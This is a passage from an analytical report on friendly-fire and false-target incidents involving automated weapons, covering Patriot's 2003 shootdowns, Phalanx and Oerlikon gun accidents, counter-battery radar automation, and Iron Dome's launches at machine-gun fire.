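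According to Hawley, after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but the battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know which mode the battery was in or forgot.

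An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he could have aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action.

### What the inquiries blamed

Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to the failure of its IFF. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot. The defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament said the rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed (Caplin, 2004).

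One of the five was the computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile. Patriot identified these missiles by their flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply. The profile covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so it was broad enough to fit a Tornado descending towards its base. The board thought the definition should have reflected the threat from Iraq, which was tiny because aircraft normally launch these missiles and Iraq had none in the air. Anything the computer labelled as an anti-radiation missile was therefore almost certainly something else.

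The identification friend or foe (IFF) system failed on both sides. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted signal, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but they could not help a crew who thought their IFF was working. The Patriot battery had never loaded the Mode 1 codes.

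An aircraft's failure to answer an identification query is good evidence that it is hostile only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. With 1,000 friendly aircraft over Iraq each day, a hypothetical 5 percent failure rate would mean 50 failures to reply a day, in a month when Patriot engaged nine real missiles.

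The crew might have identified the aircraft through someone else, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their battalion only by radio through another battery. In an MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) concluded that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

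The British board called this isolation "autonomous" operation, which has caused some confusion. An Army briefing in 2003 advised that "every effort must be made to avoid autonomous fire units", and Government Executive took this as advice against automatic mode. The briefing may instead have meant that a battery should never be out of contact with its headquarters. The distinction matters because a better radio link would fix isolation but not excessive automation, which requires changing how the system is used.

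The board also criticised the training of Patriot crews. The Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised recognising generic threats but not spotting false alarms. According to the Army briefing, officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and their skill at keeping track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

The Pentagon had evidence of the problem years before the war. CBS found a 1996 Pentagon report describing very high levels of friendly fire in tests in the early 1990s, and the military confirmed further problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, Patriots with simulated missiles would have shot down a whole formation of four F-16s. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's weapons testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS that hitting the target had received priority and money, but preventing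 friendly fire had not.

A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed. This is a fairly accurate description of the Tornado's loss. The aircraft met the programmed definition of a missile, did not answer the identification challenge and appeared as a missile on the screen. The fault therefore lay largely in the system's design and in how the Army had prepared people to use the system.

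### One error in 20,000 sorties

Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or one per 20,500 sorties. But those two aircraft accounted for 18 percent of the 11 US engagements. A pilot deciding whether to take off would care about the error rate per sortie, while the rate per engagement matters more to an officer deciding whether to fire.

Both describe the same two mistakes, and the base rate connects them. Let F be the number of friendly sorties and H the number of hostile missiles. Let e be the chance that Patriot engages a friendly aircraft on one sortie, and h the chance that it engages a hostile missile. Then

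share of engagements against friends = eF / (eF + hH)

In 2003, e was 2/41,000, and h was 1 because Patriot engaged all nine missiles it was meant to stop. In the table, e, h and the number of sorties stay the same, and only the number of missiles changes.

| Hostile missiles | Friendly sorties per missile | Friendly aircraft shot down | Share of engagements against friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,000 | 2 | 67% |
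| 9 (as in 2003) | about 4,600 | 2 | 18% |
| 100 | 410 | 2 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 41 | 2 | 0.2% |

Patriot's accuracy is the same in every row of the table. The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks, which belong towards the bottom. By the board's rounded figure, there were 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile in Iraq. With only nine missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate 22 times lower, or about one error in 450,000 sorties, to bring the friendly share down to 1 percent.

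The calculation simplifies a lot. Many sorties never went near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, each of which had many chances to make a mistake. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so the error rate per observation was far lower than one in 20,500. Two shootdowns are also too few to establish a precise rate. If errors occurred at random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5,700 sorties to one in 170,000. CBS's count of three friendly engagements out of 12 gives a higher share, 25 percent, because it includes the F-16, which Patriot never fired at.

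The error rate also varied. Commanders changed how batteries operated after the Tornado was shot down, and a heavy missile attack would probably have changed how crews behaved. If interference between radars caused the loss of the F/A-18, the number of such errors may depend more on how many radars operate close together than on how many aircraft are flying.

These problems affect the exact percentages much more than the pattern. When real missiles are rare, false alarms will make up a large share of even a very accurate system's targets. They probably made up more than 18 percent of the missile symbols on the screens, because that figure counts only engagements and leaves out spurious tracks that nobody fired at.

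### Hawley's "undisciplined automation"

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". In his e-mail, he described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley led the study and concluded that the operators' mistakes resulted from decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

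Hawley called the root of the problem "undisciplined automation". Designers automate whatever they can, and users adopt the result, without working out how this affects the operators, who are left with the remaining tasks. Hawley found that Patriot's designers and testers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train for them. Everyone assumed, without testing it, that operators would catch the computer's classification errors.

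Developers made this worse by not fully fixing Patriot's misclassification of objects, which tests had revealed, and information about the problem never reached the training courses or operating procedures. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 also encouraged a culture of trusting it "without question". The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Its board of inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard.

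In 2017, Hawley reported that a systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor had told him the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to operate at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or returning bombers, and in a war so terrible that a few mistakes would hardly matter. Patriot works lower down, among many aircraft. Hawley calls its logic "brittle" because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The mode also gave operators few points at which to influence the computer. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was to leave automatic mode off.

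Hawley's main claims have good independent support. The British board also found that crews had learned to trust the system and had not practised with false alarms, and the Defense Science Board criticised the same trust in the software. Hawley does have a stake in this explanation, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper and the shootdowns proved him right. A technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. His account also benefits from hindsight, since causes are easier to trace after an accident than before one.

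Better training might not have saved the Tornado. A more sceptical crew would still have had no IFF reply and no direct link to headquarters. Their best option would have been to wait, which could have killed them if the missile had been real. Scepticism would have helped most if the Army had also told crews that Iraq was very unlikely to fire an anti-radiation missile.

### The repairs

After the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask, but no more missiles arrived. According to Trench Art, commanders also forbade crews to put launchers on fully automatic and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF.

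The RAF's board made 12 recommendations, including more research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer planning of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added that a controller should check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and that the cockpit warning should respond to every kind of failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying out the recommendations.

By December 2004 the Army had added satellite radios at battalion headquarters and improved the software that identifies objects and matches tracks from different sensors, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*. The Defense Science Board wanted a bigger change, giving operators control of the major steps of an engagement. It also called for repairs to the Mode 4 identification system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Baker Spring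 of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, worried that an overreaction could slow future operations. Coyle thought operators could have more say without much delay.

The Army next tested a large software upgrade and a new command post that would take over firing decisions from the two people in each battery's control van. Hawley reported in 2007 that simulated friendly fire, and the conditions that lead to it, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The test unit was badly trained, so the software may not have been to blame. Hawley said his team came under enormous pressure to support releasing the upgrade and leave the problems for later. The Army's independent evaluator could require programme managers to produce a plan for fixing equipment, but not one for fixing training.

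By 2017 Hawley saw some progress. He thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. The Army had increased oversight of firing decisions, and instructors used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's labels. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

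He wanted to keep automatic operation because he considered it necessary against a mass missile attack. But he wanted users to accept that the machine makes mistakes, crews to train on hard cases until they were expert, and developers to test with real operators early enough to change the design. He was less optimistic than at the start of his career and expected accidents like those of 2003 to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Trench Art mentions unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot shot down the first F-16 that Ukraine lost, in August 2024.

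## When have automatic guns fired at the wrong target?

Patriot's computer labels each object it tracks, and in 2003 a wrong label led to the deaths of a Tornado's crew. The computer on the Phalanx, the close-in gun on most US warships, checks only whether an object is moving in a way that could make it hit the ship.

### How the Phalanx chooses and hits a target

The gun has two radars of its own. A search radar turns 90 times a minute and scans the sky, and a tracking radar with a much narrower view follows one target. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives the distance at which each stage happens. The times below are for a missile flying at 300 metres a second.

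| Distance from the ship | What happens | Seconds to impact |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5 km (10 nautical miles) | The computer starts a track | 62 |
| 9.3 km (5 nautical miles) | The tracking radar locks on | 31 |
| 3.7 km (2 nautical miles) | The gun opens fire | 12 |
| 1.5 km | The target comes within effective range | 5 |

In other descriptions, the gun opens fire at closer to one nautical mile. It can also react much faster to something that appears late. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) reported that, on its most sensitive setting, the gun can fire two seconds after detecting a target.

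Before firing, the computer applies three tests. It discards anything moving away. It checks whether the object could still turn and hit the ship, given its heading and speed. Then it checks that the speed falls between a minimum and maximum that the operator can adjust.

Once the gun is firing, the tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the barrels to close it. This corrects for wind, a worn barrel or a slight misalignment without anyone having to identify the cause of the miss. According to NavWeaps, the third round is usually on target, but this correction can't contribute much to that, because at 3,000 rounds a minute the third round leaves 0.04 seconds after the first. The gun stops firing when the target vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as it breaks up. The gun then turns to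 the next threat, and it can handle up to six at a time.

None of these tests can distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft on the same path at the same speed, and the Phalanx does not use IFF signals. Software and mechanical stops prevent the gun from firing into its own ship, but people have to keep other ships out of the line of fire. The rounds are effective to about 1.5 kilometres but can fly 5.5 kilometres, so the area where a stray round might land is about 14 times the area the gun can defend. The naval rounds are solid metal, unlike the shells used by the land-based version, which destroy themselves in the air.

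Four accidents show different ways in which such guns go wrong. Three involved the Phalanx and one a Swiss-designed Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun.

| Accident | Setting | Deaths | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS El Paso, 1989 | Probably automatic | 1 | Correct rule, wrong object |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic | 0 | Probably the same, possibly a malfunction |
| Yugiri, 1996 | Manual | 0 | Operator error |
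| Lohatla, 2007 | Disputed | 9 | Probably mechanical failure |

### The drone that was already falling

On 11 October 1989, about 80 miles off Norfolk, Virginia, the cargo ship USS El Paso was firing its Phalanx gun at a target drone in an exercise. The gun hit the drone. The drone was still approaching the ship as it fell towards the sea, so the gun fired at it again, and some of the rounds struck the bridge of the amphibious assault ship USS Iwo Jima. They killed the ship's navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injured another sailor.

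The drone was a legitimate target for the first burst. By the second it was harmless, but its movement still fitted the gun's rules for firing. Changing those rules would have had a drawback, because a damaged missile can still reach a ship and a crew would normally want the gun to keep shooting at it.

An operator on the El Paso could in principle have stopped the engagement, but something falling from 100 metres reaches the water in about 4.5 seconds, and the operator would first have had to notice that the gun had started again. Even a prompt order would have come too late for the rounds already in the air. There would have been more than 60 of these, because the gun fired 50 rounds a second and each took more than a second to reach a target 1.5 kilometres away.

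The exercise's planners had a much better chance to prevent the death, because they could have kept the Iwo Jima out of the gun's possible line of fire as it followed a falling drone. They also had a warning that close-range practice was dangerous. In February 1983 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Antrim destroyed a drone, and the wreckage bounced off the sea into the ship and killed a civilian instructor. It is unclear what the Navy changed after either death.

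### Chaff near the Missouri

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions with the frigate USS Jarrett two or three miles away. The Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Jarrett's Phalanx gun was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff, and about four rounds hit the Missouri. One went through a guest cabin and the rest bounced off. Nobody was hurt.

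Accounts agree on that much, but not on when it happened. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* places the burst during a real attack, in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi Silkworm missile. *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* (Parken, 2023) describes two alarms. In the first, before dawn, the Gloucester destroyed the Silkworm, and the Jarrett did not fire because the missile was out of its gun's range. The second came that afternoon, after the Gloucester had left. Another British destroyer, HMS Exeter, saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and warned of a missile. The Missouri launched chaff, and the Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff.

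Parken's version is probably right. The video he describes, filmed inside the Missouri, includes a second alarm that ends with an officer announcing that there is no reported missile activity. The video can't show the Jarrett's gun, so it doesn't prove during which alarm the gun fired. But the Pentagon's account leaves out the second alarm, and witnesses could easily have merged two alarms on the same day into one.

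If the burst came in the afternoon, there was no missile, and the gun's mistake was the last in a series. People on the Exeter mistook smoke for a missile launch, and the Missouri's crew reasonably responded with chaff, which gave the Jarrett's gun something to shoot at.

The accounts also differ on why the gun fired. The Pentagon says it "malfunctioned" but does not identify a fault, while Parken says it locked on to the chaff. There is some support for a malfunction, because a cloud drifting on the wind should be too slow to pass the gun's speed test. But the chaff landed between the two ships, so the cartridges that carried it may have been flying towards the Jarrett fast enough to look like a threat. The second explanation seems more likely, but it is a guess, because neither account gives the gun's speed limits or its recorded track.

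The Jarrett's crew could have prevented the burst by putting the gun on standby between alarms, but they had good reason not to. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark while its Phalanx was on standby, and 37 sailors died. That attack killed almost four times as many people as the four accidents in the table combined. There is no public record of any change to the gun or its procedures after the Missouri incident. The Navy's official statement, issued six and a half months after the war, described the damage as "superficial".

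### The order to fire on the Yugiri

On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was taking part in an exercise west of Hawaii. A US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, the exercise tested how quickly the crew could identify the aircraft, find the target behind it and open fire. The gun locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes.

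Early reports blamed the gun. Japanese defence officials said that it was supposed to be programmed so that it could not hit the aircraft. It is hard to see how the gun's standard tests could have ensured this, because an aircraft and the target it tows fly in the same direction at the same speed, separated only by the length of the cable.

Sources disagree about the length of the cable between the aircraft and the target by a factor of more than 50. A Japanese official said it was 100 metres, US officials said about 2.5 miles, and the user-edited Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009) gives 5.5 to 6 kilometres. The Japanese official's figure is implausible because the aircraft was flying at 340 knots, or 175 metres a second, so a target on a 100-metre cable would have followed only 0.6 seconds behind it, leaving no safe moment to fire.

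With a cable of 4 kilometres (about 2.5 miles), there was plenty of time. If the aircraft flew almost directly over the ship, after 8.5 seconds it would have been 1.5 kilometres past it, beyond the gun's effective range, while the target was still 2.5 kilometres away on the other side. The crew would then have had about six more seconds before the target came within effective range. By then the aircraft would also have been moving away, so it would have failed the Phalanx's first test.

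The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reported that the Japanese investigation found the gunnery officer had ordered fire before contacting the aircraft to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake. NavWeaps adds that the gun was in manual control. So although the radar had picked out the wrong object, a person decided to fire, and either officer could have stopped the firing.

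Radars had made this kind of mistake before. A NavWeaps article by someone who served on the destroyer USS Halsey Powell describes an incident in 1967, when the radar aiming the ship's guns locked on to an aircraft's tow cable and began to follow it towards the aircraft. A shell exploded about halfway along the cable and cut it. The operators had been warned that the radar could do this.

After the Yugiri accident, US and Japanese officials suspended live firing by the ships in the exercise until the investigation ended, and Japan said it would discipline both officers. Later versions of the Phalanx have cameras that let an operator look at a target before firing. The Navy added them mainly to defend against small boats, but they would have helped in this case because the weather was clear and an A-6 looks nothing like a two-metre target.

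### The runaway gun at Lohatla

The worst of the four accidents happened on land. On 12 October 2007 South African soldiers were firing a row of five anti-aircraft guns at an army training centre in Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. One of them, an Oerlikon GDF-005 with two 35-millimetre barrels, jammed. It then swung round out of control while firing explosive shells, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14.

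A crew can aim this gun through a computerised sight, or a separate radar can aim it automatically. Some reports said the gun had switched itself into automatic mode after it jammed, and headlines about a robot gun followed. In 2008 the South African military's inquiry blamed a small metal pin that had sheared, while other people blamed poor training.

A broken pin could explain why the gun swung out of control, but it doesn't by itself explain why the gun fired. The gun must also have been firing already, or a command to fire must still have been active when the jam cleared. A software fault could explain both the swing and the firing. Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South African anti-aircraft guns in the 1990s, said he could not believe the cause was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials, where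 it knocked down the poles and rope that testers had put up to hold it back.

The mechanical explanation is still better supported, because the investigators examined the gun and identified a specific broken part, while nobody has published a specific software fault. But the inquiry was not independent, and Young's story is a reason to doubt that the pin was the whole cause. On either explanation, there is no sign that the gun detected the soldiers and classified them as a threat. A gun locked on to a target stays pointed at it, but this one sprayed shells around the firing position.

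Stopping the gun would have been very difficult because its two barrels together fire about 18 shells a second. An officer reportedly tried to shut it down and failed. A solid barrier to stop the barrels turning towards the other crews would have worked whether the fault was in a mechanical pin or the software. It is unclear whether the army added one.

### Why there is still no accident rate

These guns are very common. The Phalanx's makers have built about 900, and NavWeaps listed 23 allied navies using it in 2009. Published national inventories of the towed Oerlikon gun add up to roughly 2,000, though many are in reserve or storage.

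As with Patriot, the error rate is better measured per hour in automatic mode than per gun, since a gun on standby can't select a wrong target. If 500 Phalanx guns had each spent 100 hours a year in automatic mode for 40 years, the El Paso and Jarrett accidents would amount to one wrong-target firing per million hours. At 1,000 hours a year, the rate would be one per 10 million. No public information shows which figure is closer.

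Even an accurate count of operating hours would combine very different conditions. Exercises put friendly ships and aircraft unusually close to a gun that is about to fire, while a ship patrolling the open ocean may have nothing within range for weeks. Combat use is rarer still, and the best-known success is USS Gravely's interception of a Houthi missile in 2024.

The list of accidents is probably also incomplete. Two Phalanx incidents are on the public record partly because the ammunition was made of depleted uranium. The Pentagon described the Missouri incident in an investigation of soldiers' exposure to the material. The US nuclear regulator recorded the other incident, in May 1994, when the cruiser USS Lake Erie accidentally fired two rounds over Hawaii during maintenance in port. A burst of tungsten rounds that fell harmlessly into the sea would have left much less documentation. If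 Young's recollection is accurate, Oerlikon guns had also run out of control several times before Lohatla, without anyone outside the trials hearing of it.

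## How far is return fire against artillery and rockets automated?

Counter-battery fire attacks the gun or launcher that has just fired, rather than the incoming weapon, as a ship's Phalanx gun does. A radar locates the target from the path of its shells. A mistake can therefore put high explosive on a place many kilometres away, sometimes across a border, where nobody has fired. In the US Army's system, machines do almost everything up to the request for fire and can also choose the weapon, but people still clear the shot and fire it.

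### From a shell in the air to a gun on the map

The U.S. Army's older artillery-locating radars are the Firefinders (the Q-36 and Q-37), and the newer one is the Q-53. *Field Artillery Target Acquisition* (2015), an Army manual for the soldiers who run them, explains how a Firefinder works. The radar sends a line of beams, called the search fence, along the top of the terrain. When something crosses the fence, the computer predicts its next position, as Patriot's does, and points a beam there to check. It rejects anything that is not following an arc like a shell's. The radar then tracks the object for 3 to 5 seconds (Q-36) or 5 to 8 seconds (Q-37), and the computer extends the arc backwards to find the gun and forwards to find the point of impact.

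Small errors in the radar's measurements or the map can misplace the gun. Suppose the radar first sees a shell 1,000 metres up, climbing at 45 degrees. If we ignore the curve of the path, the gun is 1,000 metres back along the ground. If the radar measures the angle as 45.5 degrees, the computer puts the gun 983 metres back, which is 17 metres off. For a shell first seen at 2,000 metres, the same mistake causes twice the error. On this path, a 50-metre error in the map's height for the gun's position moves the answer by another 50 metres, so operators sometimes have to correct the height by hand.

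For a cannon 20 kilometres away, the Army expects half of the Q-37 radar's location estimates to fall within 70 metres of the gun and nine in ten within 180 metres. It expects half of the Q-53 radar's estimates to fall within 60 metres when the radar scans a 90-degree sector, and within 200 metres when it rotates to cover every direction.

These errors are large compared with the area one shell affects. The Korea Times (2010) reported that a shell from South Korea's K9 howitzer can devastate an area 50 metres across. If the radar's errors follow a bell curve and the Q-37's error is 70 metres, a shell that landed exactly where the radar located the gun would have about an 8 percent chance of catching it within that area. Counter-battery fire therefore usually takes many shells, and the same number are fired if the location is false.

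### Who approves the shot

Officers draw zones on the map before the fighting starts. If the computer predicts that a shell will land in a "critical friendly zone", which contains something the commander wants to protect, the radar sends a top-priority request for fire on the gun. According to the U.S. Army manual, this happens automatically unless the radar operator overrides it. A shell fired from a zone around suspected enemy guns produces a second-priority request. The radar ignores all firing from inside a "censor zone", which is usually drawn around friendly guns. If a badly drawn censor zone includes an enemy gun, the radar ignores that gun even while it is shelling a protected unit.

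The request goes to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, or AFATDS, the software that connects the Army's radars, headquarters and guns. AFATDS checks whether the report meets the commander's standards for reliability, accuracy and age. If it does, the software compares the target with others and looks for a weapon that can reach it. Reports that don't meet the standards go on a list of suspected targets and expire after a set time unless other reports strengthen them.

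Hughes (1995), in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)*, gave an example of a shot that breaks a rule. When the software pairs a target with a missile whose path crosses an air corridor, an amber warning appears. The operator presses "OK" to ask for coordination, and the staff who work with the air force approve or refuse. Hughes added that, ideally, the process would need no operator at that headquarters, and that the designers had planned it this way.

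| Step | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track | Finds the shell and follows its arc for 3 to 8 seconds | Chooses the sector and decides when to switch on the radar |
| Locate | Calculates the gun's position and the point of impact | Corrects the ground height if necessary |
| Request fire | Sends the request according to preset zones | Draws the zones and can override a request |
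| Choose a weapon | Checks the rules and matches the target to a weapon | Sets the rules and handles conflicts |
| Clear the shot | Displays known conflicts | Makes sure that friendly forces are out of the way |
| Fire | Sends the mission to the guns | Loads and fires |

A "quickfire channel" shortens this chain by sending the radar's report straight to a gun battery. The manual still requires the battery to follow the procedures for clearing a shot. But for the smaller Q-50 radar, it also suggests clearing a zone in advance and keeping a gun aimed at its centre. When a report arrives from that zone, the crew has little left to do before firing. The officer who cleared the zone has made most of the decision to fire without knowing whether the report would be true.

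The manual and the incidents below include no case of guns returning fire without a person authorising it. An unpublicised case is possible, because computers already pass each other the target's location and the choice of weapon, so automating the authorisation would be a small technical step for a gun that can load itself.

StrategyPage (2011) reported that ARTHUR, a Swedish-designed radar that South Korea also uses, allows return fire in under a minute from detection. It also reported that the radar locates guns to within two metres, which is hard to believe compared with the American figures, but a minute is plausible if the gun returning fire is loaded and somebody has already cleared the target. The response takes longer if the radar is off when the attack starts. Crews often leave it off until a planned moment or until someone reports incoming shells, because an enemy can locate a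 radar from its signals.

### False targets in the desert

In June 2015 the Army tested the Q-53 counterfire radar for 500 hours at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, during which crews fired 1,542 shells, mortar rounds and rockets. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported the results in *AN/TPQ-53 (Q-53) Counterfire Radar Initial Operational Test and Evaluation Report* (2015). The Army allowed one false target for every 12 hours of transmission.

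| Setting | False targets per 12 hours, in general | Near an airfield |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating, 360 degrees | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed, 90 degrees, normal | 0.7 | 6 |
| Fixed, 90 degrees, short range | 6.6 | 5 |

The zero comes from only 11 hours of operation, so it is weak evidence that aircraft don't confuse the rotating radar. The short-range rate is also an average, and false targets sometimes came in bursts. One radar reported 23 in 1.8 hours, or about one every five minutes. The operator couldn't distinguish them from real targets, so the power to override a request would have helped little. DOT&E warned of the risk of units "firing at non-enemy locations", but did not say that this had happened.

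The radar also missed real attacks. When several mortars fired together, a standard technique in many armies, it tended to merge their rounds into one large object that looked like an aircraft. The kind of test that stops a radar from mistaking an airliner for a shell then screened out the object, so the radar reported no target in some of the heaviest attacks.

The Army planned software fixes, and StrategyPage's *Revised And Repaired Son Of Firefinder* (2017) reported that further tests had verified them. The Army also planned to double the permitted rate from one false target every 12 hours to one every six. Even the 12-hour limit allows about 60 false targets a month from a radar that runs continuously. Those would be a small share of the radar's reports in heavy fighting, when it detects thousands of real shells, but 60 of 61 reports on a quiet border with one real attack that month.

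### Machine-gun fire over Gaza

Israel's Iron Dome uses the same kind of calculation to decide which rockets to intercept. Shortly before midnight on 25 March 2018, during a large Hamas live-fire exercise in Gaza, its radar detected machine-gun fire and the system misidentified it as rockets heading for Zikim, an Israeli community just north of the strip. Sirens sounded in several districts, thousands of people ran to shelters, and interceptors went up one after another.

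Reports disagree on how many interceptors Iron Dome launched at the gunfire. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) gives 10, while *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) gives about 20. The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* lists salvos of five, three and four, which add up to 12, not the 11 in its headline. A total of 10 to 12 seems most likely because The War Zone worked from videos of the launches. At about $50,000 each, that many interceptors would have cost $500,000 to $600,000.

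Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, denied any human or technical error. He said the army had made the system more sensitive because of demonstrations planned in Gaza, and that the object "acted ballistically for all intents and purposes". A heavy machine gun fired upwards can indeed send a bullet more than six kilometres along an arc, and the range that night was five kilometres, according to Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*. The radar may have measured the path correctly while the computer misidentified the object. The War Zone found the explanation odd and suspected that the army might be hiding a weakness in the system.

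The army should have known that this could happen, because on 17 November 2015 gunfire inside Gaza had set off a siren and caused the Ashkelon battery to launch an interceptor, which exploded in mid-air without a target. Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) attributed that launch to high sensitivity after an upgrade.

A person did take part in the decision in 2018. Haimovich said "we had five seconds to decide" and, Ahronheim reports, praised the battery commander for choosing to intercept. Because the commander had so little time to check, the sensitivity the army had set beforehand probably mattered more than the commander's approval.

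Haimovich argued that he could accept more false alarms in quiet times. In a war he would save interceptors for the clearest threats, but on an ordinary night he had plenty, and a missed rocket could kill someone. However, as with Patriot, a larger share of alarms are false when real threats are rare, and Hamas's exercise had also filled the air with harmless bullets. His reasoning holds if false alarms only waste interceptors, but Gross mentions that people who hear too many false sirens may stop running to shelters.

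The false alarm may have had more serious consequences in Gaza. That night Israeli tanks shelled two Hamas observation posts in the north of the strip. Gross describes this as retaliation for the false alarm, but suggests that the army may have wrongly believed the gunfire was aimed at Israel. Zitun reports that news of the tank fire came about two hours after the alarm. At that point the army repeated that machine guns had set off the system, and said it took any fire towards Israel seriously.

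The second explanation is more likely, because the army had announced soon after the launches that there had been no rockets. If so, the tanks were responding to real bullets whose purpose the army had misjudged. The alarm may still have contributed, since gunfire during a Hamas exercise would probably have attracted much less attention if it hadn't sent thousands of Israelis to shelters. There is no sign that a computer directed the tanks. People ordered the attack and had far longer than five seconds to decide.

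### Yeonpyeong, November 2010

In February 2010, after North Korea fired artillery near the disputed sea border, South Korea put Q-36 radars on the islands of Yeonpyeong and Baengnyeong (AFP, *S.Korea deploys Firefinder radar after N.Korea barrage*, 2010). On 23 November, North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong. *Military under fire for passive responses* (Jung, 2010) counts 170 shells, which killed two marines and two civilians. About 150 of them fell in the first 12 minutes.

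According to The Korea Times' *S. Korea beefs up military capabilities near west sea border* (2011), the radars did not work during the attack, so the South Koreans never found the exact position of a battery on Mudo, an islet 12 kilometres away. Their howitzers still fired back 13 minutes after the attack began, firing over 80 shells in total.

Without good radar data, the return fire appears to have done little. Kim Moo-sung, a leader of the governing party, used satellite photographs to argue that only 45 of the 80 shells had hit land, most of them on hills near the North Korean guns. The Korea Times also reported that others thought shells landing between barracks had probably done substantial damage. Satellite photographs can show where shells fell but not how many soldiers they killed, so they are better evidence of poor aim than of low casualties.

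People under fire can still retaliate when their radar detects nothing, because they can see the explosions. In this case, the radar's failure probably made the retaliation less accurate. The defence minister was then criticised at home for responding too weakly, and over the next year South Korea spent 230.9 billion won on better detection equipment and weapons for the islands. About a decade later, Yang reported in *Artillery Detection Radar Failure Rate Increasingly Severe* that South Korea's counter-battery radars were breaking down about once a week.

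### One round in August 2015

The exchange of 20 August 2015 depended much more on the radar. Tension was already high because a landmine had maimed two South Korean soldiers and the South had responded by broadcasting propaganda across the border by loudspeaker for the first time in 11 years.

At 3.52 p.m. a South Korean radar detected a single round, apparently from an anti-aircraft gun. NK News gives its calibre as 14.5 millimetres, the size of a heavy machine-gun bullet, the sort of object that would confuse Iron Dome three years later. At 4.12 p.m. larger shells fell about 700 metres south of the border, three according to NK News and two according to *Another 48 Hours* (Kim, 2015). The South Koreans calculated where the fire had come from and fired 29 shells back at 5.04 p.m.

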